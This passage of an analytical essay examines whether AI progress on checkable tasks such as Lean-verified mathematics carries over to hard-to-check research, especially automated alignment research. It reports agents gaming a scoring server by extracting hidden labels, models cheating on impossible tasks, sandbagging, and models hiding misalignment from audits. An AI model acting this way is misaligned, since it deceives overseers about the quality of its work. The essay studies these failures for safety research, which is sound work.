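That is very weak evidence that quality falls without a check. The withdrawals involved only one error that spread. If 58% of the manuscripts had no Lean proof and errors were equally common in both groups, one error would start in an unchecked manuscript 58% of the time. Even three independent errors would all fall in the unchecked group about 20% of the time.

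Nobody yet knows what share of the unformalized proofs are wrong, which would be the more useful figure. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 groups of results for new mathematical ideas, but did not run any of the Lean code or certify the proofs.

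Mowshowitz argues that the model must be good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had done so. He adds that the published summaries of its reasoning show that it spent a large share of its effort on verification. This is reasonable evidence that the manuscripts are not mostly nonsense, but errors are hard to find in a proof that nobody can follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. There may therefore be more errors than were found in the first weeks.

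It is also unclear how well outside scrutiny worked in the case where this should have been easiest to tell, because sources disagree about who found the sign error. OpenAI says an internal audit found it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas *Scientific American* credits outside experts.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland has asked it to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If people or other models removed bad proofs before the release, the error rate among the published results depends partly on how well they did so. The split between formalized and unformalized results may not be random either. A result may lack a Lean proof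 because nobody tried to write one, or because the attempt exposed a gap.

An earlier test, First Proof, gives some idea of how quickly models have improved. It appeared in February 2026 and consisted of ten unpublished research problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried an internal model with some help from human experts and at first thought six of its solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one.

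If most of the unformalized October proofs turn out to be correct, they will show a large improvement on work that takes specialists weeks or months to check. But OpenAI may have trained the model with a learned grader for written proofs, as DeepSeek did. If so, these proofs resemble the model's training tasks more than the lack of Lean files suggests.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

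The formalized results need some human judgement too. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the Lean proof did not match the written one. If so, the Lean proof does not show that the written one is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

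A proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem was stated correctly, and the statement is easy to get wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then revealed mistakes in 11 of the translations. The audits also revealed that seven other theorems were false as published because they lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

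Lean also doesn't check whether a paper explains its ideas or credits earlier work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other authors better. These are the impressions of a few readers who chose which papers to open, but they suggest that a model can do impressive work in the part of mathematics that can be checked while its writing remains erratic.

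In late October, OpenAI claimed another result, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Producing the proof no longer seems to be the slowest part of the work.

### Slow checks and scarce practice

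Mathematics may be a misleading guide to other sciences, where checking an idea can take much longer. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers on his podcast, supports this with an example from astronomy. Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun, but critics rejected the idea because the stars would then appear to shift during the year. They do shift, but too little to see without good instruments, and nobody measured the shift until 1838.

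Earlier checks could favour the wrong theory. Patel points out that when Copernicus published his Sun-centred model in 1543, its predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, and it was no simpler. An AI trained at that time with a reward for predictive accuracy would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's model. Copernicus's model correctly implied that Venus would show phases like the Moon's, which Galileo later observed, but so did Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth.

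The same reasoning can also succeed once and fail the next time. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune almost exactly where the calculations put it. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, because Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. Astronomers had no reliable way of knowing in advance which of the two planets was real.

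Patel concludes that nobody can easily build a reinforcement-learning loop for big conceptual breakthroughs. This is a good reason to doubt that RLVR can train such work directly, but skill learned elsewhere might still carry over. Scientists accepted a moving Earth long before 1838, so they were using judgement that did not depend on the final check. Patel grants this, but says nobody understands that judgement well enough to write it down as a reward. A model might still have absorbed some of it from scientific writing, and training on other problems might bring it out. His examples are also among the largest changes in the history of science, and most research is less ambitious.

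He also argues that cheap repeated practice matters as much as checkability. RLVR needs repeated attempts, which cost little in mathematics. OpenAI's average published result took computing equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. By contrast, eight attempts at one question in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would take 48 agent-days and could use $24,000 of model credit, and experts would then have to read eight papers. Even if the experts made no mistakes, a model would get very little practice for the money.

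Lack of practice could therefore explain some of the weakness that people attribute to the difficulty of checking the work. A business's profits, for example, are fairly easy to measure, but nobody can run the same business a thousand times from the same starting point. If models do badly at running businesses too, better judges of research would not be enough to make them good researchers. Developers would also need to give them practice that is easier to repeat, such as simulations or shorter tasks whose lessons carry over.

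### Whether the gap will close

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If this continues, it says, systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The philosopher Toby Ord, however, thinks AI systems improve less on tasks without a check than on checkable ones, and may level off at a lower standard.

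Slower improvement on hard-to-check work would have different consequences from a lower ceiling. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months on checkable work and every eight months on other work. Over two years, it would grow 64-fold on checkable work and eightfold on other work. Other work would still reach 64-fold after four years, but if it levelled off at eightfold, more training of the same kind would never close the gap. The mathematics-trained model of Yin and colleagues showed something like a ceiling on chat benchmarks, but one small model is a poor basis for a forecast.

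Anthropic's figures give little evidence about which of these is happening. Software usually has tests, and the share of merged code written by the model measures how much it writes, not how good its decisions are. Kirgis and colleagues observe that most evaluations of automated AI research use tasks with a fixed metric that a program can score. A steady trend on those tasks is compatible with both Ord's view and Anthropic's.

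Evidence on work that is hard to check is thin and mixed. The progress from First Proof to the October manuscripts, if the proofs hold up, would be evidence against a low ceiling on AI performance in work that is slow to check but has a definite answer. The two rejected research papers show a large gap in mid-2026 but not whether it is shrinking. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, which would give the first comparable measurements over time.

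Users could think the gap has closed when it has not. Greenblatt thinks models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially where checking is hard. He found Opus 4.6 less likely than Opus 4.5 to leave tasks badly incomplete but more likely to cheat, although he had also begun to give it different tasks. He notes that a later model, Mythos Preview, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to.

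He gives about a 70% chance that the specific faults he describes will be much reduced by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that they will have almost disappeared. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for Opus 4.6. He expects similar faults to persist on conceptually confusing work where experts disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the task, because companies have less commercial reason to fix them there.

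## Automated alignment research, where the inference would be used

AI developers plan to give AI systems a growing share of safety research, which includes a lot of the conceptually confusing work where Greenblatt expects faults to persist. In the version of this plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, agents first take over experimental work, such as writing code and attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Researchers and agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model.

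If the researchers found no way to align the next model, they would know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything but still produce convincing research with errors that nobody notices. The developer would then deploy a dangerous model, believing it was safe. To prevent this, the agents would need to be good at judgements that people can't reliably grade, and the inference from checkable tasks is supposed to show that they are.

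### Widening the range of training tasks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the inference in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning today with the early history of language models. GPT-1, which he recalls was trained on fan fiction, generalized poorly to other kinds of text. Models began to generalize when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression, although it had never seen that exact list.

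He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He says they aim to collect enough variety for the model to generalize, not to cover every skill. When Patel suggested that so much emphasis on verification implied a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei replied that models already show "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but he cited no measurements in that exchange.

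Amodei is 90% confident that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects models to do all the checkable tasks and only some of the others.

The comparison with GPT-2 has a weak point. Every text supplies the correct next word, so OpenAI could add almost any kind of writing to the training data. Developers can't broaden reinforcement learning in the same way, because however many tasks they add, they can't include the ones nobody can grade. Amodei's examples can mostly be checked, even if checking is slow or expensive. People can see whether a spacecraft reaches Mars, and readers can say whether they like a novel. Success on such tasks would be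 impressive, but it wouldn't show how well models do on questions that people confidently get wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues reply to Amodei directly. They accept that models do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but attribute this to training on similar tasks with feedback from people or from the model's own critiques. If they are right, a model's success at writing, which people can judge, gives no reason to expect good judgement where human feedback is unreliable. They don't test this explanation, but it partly fits the results of Yin and colleagues, who found that chat training with a reward model improved chat far more than mathematics training did.

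### Predicting the results of honesty tests

A more targeted approach is to train on a proxy that closely resembles the task that matters. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is behaving honestly. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations and grade its predictions by running the evaluations.

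This might work because both tasks involve predicting how models behave. A model that predicts the results well may have learned what makes other models lie, which would help it design a new experiment.

This training can fail if the existing evaluations are flawed. Suppose a subject model tells the truth whenever it recognizes a test and lies in ordinary use. The evaluations record it as honest, so the training rewards the predictor for answering "honest". A predictor that fully understands the deception gives this answer because it correctly predicts the test result, but so does a predictor that has only learned which models tend to pass. If the developers then ask for a new experiment, the first predictor might design one that exposes the deception, while the second might design another test that the subject model would pass.

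The developers can't tell from the training scores which predictor they have. They could look at the experiments it designs, but to judge them they would need to know which designs reveal dishonesty, and they used the proxy because they didn't know that. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it.

This may be slightly too strong, because researchers can create models that lie in known ways and score each proposed experiment by whether it catches them. They could then identify a designer whose experiments catch none of these models. The scores would be less informative about lies that nobody planted. In the 2024 study of hurried reviewers, a detector that worked on planted flaws did little better than chance on flaws that emerged from training.

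Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict, without grading the true task, which proxies will carry over to it. Or they could get better at grading the true task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge. They could then train on the true task directly, although a proxy might still require fewer resources.

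Breaking the task into parts also creates difficulties. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until a person needs to settle only one disputed step. That step might be how well results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to the next real model, and experts may disagree about it. The parts of a safety assessment are also probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't have a good way to recombine them.

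### A researcher as good as people

Leike's plan is meant to avoid most of this leap. He concedes in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods add little. If he is right, those experiments provide little evidence about fuzzy tasks that do benefit from careful reasoning but have no labels.

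He thinks automated alignment research could go ahead anyway, because researchers can already measure progress in many areas. They measure weak-to-strong methods by the performance gap recovered (PGR), and automated audits score how well a released model behaves. In other areas, he suggests writing a rubric, letting automated researchers optimize for it, and refining the rubric until exploiting it is harder than doing interesting work.

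Models might lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. If so, Leike would train them on examples of it, or let them try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. He adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a small part of alignment researchers' time, so automating just the engineering would let researchers do much more.

Filtering and repetition work well against some errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents report 1,000 findings, of which 10 are sound, and that a filter passes 90% of the sound findings and 5% of the others. About 9 sound and 50 unsound findings pass, so only about 15% of those that pass are sound. If a second check is equally good and makes independent mistakes, the share rises to about 77%. If both checks miss the same flaw, the 50 unsound findings pass again. Repeating an experiment removes results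 that arose by chance, but it usually doesn't reveal that the experiment measures the wrong thing.

Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, raised this problem in a comment on Leike's post. He argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, whereas closely related models running a field could all make the same mistakes. He also thought reviewers could not isolate the fuzzy parts of the work. A model that writes code for an experiment decides along the way what to plot and which patterns to report, and nobody has time to review every such decision.

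Another of Pfau's objections is that models rely on human examples to extend their ability from checkable work to work that can't be checked. Mathematicians publish explanations along with their proofs, so a model that gets better at proving things can draw on their writing to explain what it has proved. Once models work beyond what people have done, there are no such examples, and training has to rely more on people's preferences between explanations, which Pfau considers a much shakier signal.

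Leike answered that a human-level automated researcher would not have to generalize far beyond human ability, and that developers could collect data from alignment researchers doing the work they want to automate. He said it was not clear how to go much further, and left that problem to the automated researcher. On shared errors, he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to adjust the models' instructions when they found a pattern of mistakes. He thought most of the small decisions hardly mattered, but he called the need for better performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

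Pfau's remaining worry was that models might become too good in ways people can't follow. An agent that does many papers' worth of work in a week could develop an intuition for what is productive that it can't put into words, much as experienced scientists do. Developers would then have to let that intuition guide the research or give up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

If Leike is right about the data, the plan needs much less from the inference until models reach human level, because the models learn from examples of the true task. They would also learn whatever mistakes the researchers share. That might be acceptable if the alternative is the same researchers working more slowly. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in automated research to be harder to catch than errors in human research:

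- Training for reviewers' approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, which tells the model under test what the experiment is for.
- Agents produce far more work, so people have less time to review each piece.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

Only the last requires models to be better than people, and Leike postpones it in his reply. The others could arise in a human-level system that learned from excellent data.

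### Failures that people can still recognize

Leike's optimism comes largely from automated audits, in which one model puts the target model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to elicit misconduct, and another judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal over six months of 2025. Adding some training data and prompts reduced one kind of misconduct by AI agents to essentially zero. Leike says users' impressions and tests of models' internal workings also suggest improvement, but he calls the audits very imperfect.

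Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, looks at much the same evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He agrees that current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried, because the misalignment developers have seen so far is the kind people can verify. Some transcripts are now so long that a reviewer needs a model's help to get through them, but he thinks the models are just doing a lot of work, none of it fundamentally beyond human understanding. An audit's judge can count misconduct that it recognizes, so a falling score is good evidence that recognizable misconduct is declining.

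He expects harder cases because he thinks training selects among the characters a model can play. A weak model plays a superintelligent AI badly, so training favours less ambitious characters, whose misconduct tends to be crude, such as blackmail. A more capable model could play a superintelligent AI well enough for training to select that character instead, and if the character were misaligned, it might hide this well. He worries most about extensive training on long tasks, such as running a business, because it could reward gathering resources and influence. At the beginning of 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem, and he thinks developers have barely begun such training.

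Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but he expects people to be heavily involved when the hard problems arrive. People may have to solve some of those problems just to align the automated researcher. If they haven't worked on the problems themselves, they also won't know what to ask it to do or how well it is doing. He has some hope for examining models' internal activations, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but it is unclear whether it would also get better at not thinking about the pretense.

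### Nine agents and a score to raise

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an attempt to automate research in one of the areas that Leike calls measurable. The goal was to improve weak-to-strong generalization from a model with half a billion parameters to one with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer.

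Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel. Each agent received a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and could propose ideas, train models and share its findings with the others. The agents never received the correct labels for the training or test examples. They submitted predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

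After five days and 800 total hours of agent time, the best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. When the agents weren't given different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and their best score was lower, though still almost three times the human score.

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set worked as a practice set, and the 0.97 partly reflects picking whatever scored best. Applying the methods to new data was a fairer test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging programs. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on programs worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

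The researchers also used Anthropic's production systems to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4. It estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then combines that estimate with the strong model's own judgment to correct the labels. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of the top ones, and it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The researchers may therefore never have tried the method that scored 0.97 on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited Sonnet's judgments poorly, since they asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

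The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On programming, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing the prediction for a single example and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers were able to detect and disqualify such entries because people still understood what the agents had done. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

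This is good evidence that agents can do research when a program scores the outcome. Wen and colleagues hope that agents will also find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects. Developers could then use it to train models on fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project, with people as the weak supervisors. The chat problem would then be a training proxy for supervising research, and the objection to proxies would apply. A small model's mistakes about chat replies may have little in common with people's mistakes about research plans, and calculating a PGR for research plans would require correct answers that nobody has. A commenter on Leike's post similarly complained that researchers can compute a PGR that doesn't capture the hard part of the problem.

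The modest results on programs and on Sonnet are some evidence for this worry, because the methods had trouble transferring even between tasks with known answers. But they aren't decisive, because one production trial of one method, with a simple way of asking for the model's opinion, is weak evidence of what a better search could find.

### Automating repairs for known failures

A follow-up in August gave better results on new data. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model's performance on three to five public benchmarks.

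The score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement on each benchmark. If a method achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is a third, but the geometric mean is

$$(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0)^{1/3} = 0$$

An agent therefore gained nothing by mastering some of the benchmarks if it neglected another. Monitors read the code before each run, and a separate program disqualified methods that damaged the model's general ability.

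For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the fault in almost every set of simulated conversations with an auditing model. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the results didn't generalize. More varied training targets led to better transfer, which supports part of Amodei's argument.

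The agents also beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the ideas addressed, usually within hours. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and respond that here an objective benchmark decides whether a repair works, so a fallible human doesn't have to. That is true once someone has chosen the benchmarks, but people, not the agents, had to judge that the tests for deception measure deception. The unseen benchmark and the simulated conversations make it less likely that the agents only learned to pass particular tests, but they can't reveal a kind of deception that all the tests miss.

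### An assistant that writes its own experiments

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce that would give people more to check. Transluce wants to build an assistant that can answer questions about another AI system, such as whether that system has an objective it would not admit to. The assistant would first train on a large body of experiments on that system. It would then train by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on oversight tasks with verified results, and finally learn to answer open questions in ordinary language.

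Every experiment takes the form of a short program that does something to the subject model and measures the result. One of Steinhardt's examples looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability:

1. The program takes a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The subject model attempts each task twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without it.
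4. Another model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
5. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The assistant learns to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. For example, it may be told that the drop exceeds 1.5 points and have to propose a description that would produce such a drop. Anyone can check its answer by running the program, so Steinhardt claims that the training data "can never be 'wrong'". He hypothesizes that programs of this kind can express every well-defined question about oversight. When a person asks the finished assistant a question, it would turn the question into a program and find data that satisfies it, and the person could run the code to check the result.

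The last step protects against some mistakes. If individual ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.63. A drop of more than 1.5 would occur by chance for about 0.9% of descriptions on which the label has no effect. An assistant that searched 1,000 such descriptions would find about nine false alarms. Running the program again would expose nearly all of them.

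It would not expose a flaw in the program's design. The label might distract the subject model and lower its performance even if the model wasn't trying to hide its ability. More seriously, a model that recognized the unlabelled problems as test questions might underperform on both sets. Both ratings would then be equally low, so the program would correctly calculate a difference below 1.5 but wrongly report no sandbagging every time.

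The plan therefore has the same gap as a machine-checked proof, because a person still has to judge whether the program tests the intended claim, and "sandbagging" is a much less precise idea than most theorems. Still, a person judging a 15-line experiment is in a better position than one who has to accept or reject a verdict. People can rely less on the inference if the assistant's questions translate into short programs. But if an adequate program for detecting hidden objectives is too complicated to read, they have to trust the model again.

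### Tests with answers held back

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure whether training on a proxy works for hard-to-supervise tasks. The first uses tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. Researchers could train a model on a proxy, or with supervision from novices, and have experts grade the results. They could also test whether a method such as debate brings novices' verdicts closer to the experts'.

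The novices in such a test should make the same mistakes as one another, rather than merely guess, so that the test resembles the real problem. Flawed statistical arguments that most laypeople find convincing but statisticians reject might work well. Before training anything, researchers could measure how often the novices agree on wrong answers, which few of the experiments described in earlier sections did.

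Their other suggestion uses research that finished after a model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training text. The model can't have read the results, but people now know them. Researchers could train copies of a model on different proxies, such as predicting experimental results or solving mathematics problems, and see which copy does best on the finished projects. They could also give a model the notes and code from partway through a project and compare what it does next with what the original team did.

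Finished research has an advantage that expert grading lacks, because some results surprise the experts. Suppose researchers collect 200 settled yes-or-no questions, together with predictions that specialists made beforehand, and the specialists were mostly wrong about 40 of them. With invented scores, two training proxies might compare like this:

| Training proxy | Specialists were right (160 questions) | Specialists were wrong (40 questions) | All questions |
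|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Proxy A has the higher total, but it seems to have taught the model to match specialists' expectations. A developer who wants help where specialists go wrong would do better with Proxy B. Questions like the 40 surprising ones can distinguish a model that learned to give correct answers from one that learned to win approval, and here the right answers come from real-world facts rather than from a deliberately faulty grader.

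These questions would be a selected group, like forecasts that come true or fail, because projects that finish within a year or two tend to have results that somebody could measure. Another difficulty is that a preprint or a talk may have revealed a result before the cutoff.

Researchers also have to choose between testing recent models and having a large set of questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that older models have earlier training cutoffs, so more research has finished since then. But a proxy that works with an older model might fail with a stronger one, as may have happened when Anthropic moved a method from a 4-billion-parameter model to Sonnet 4. The reverse could also happen.
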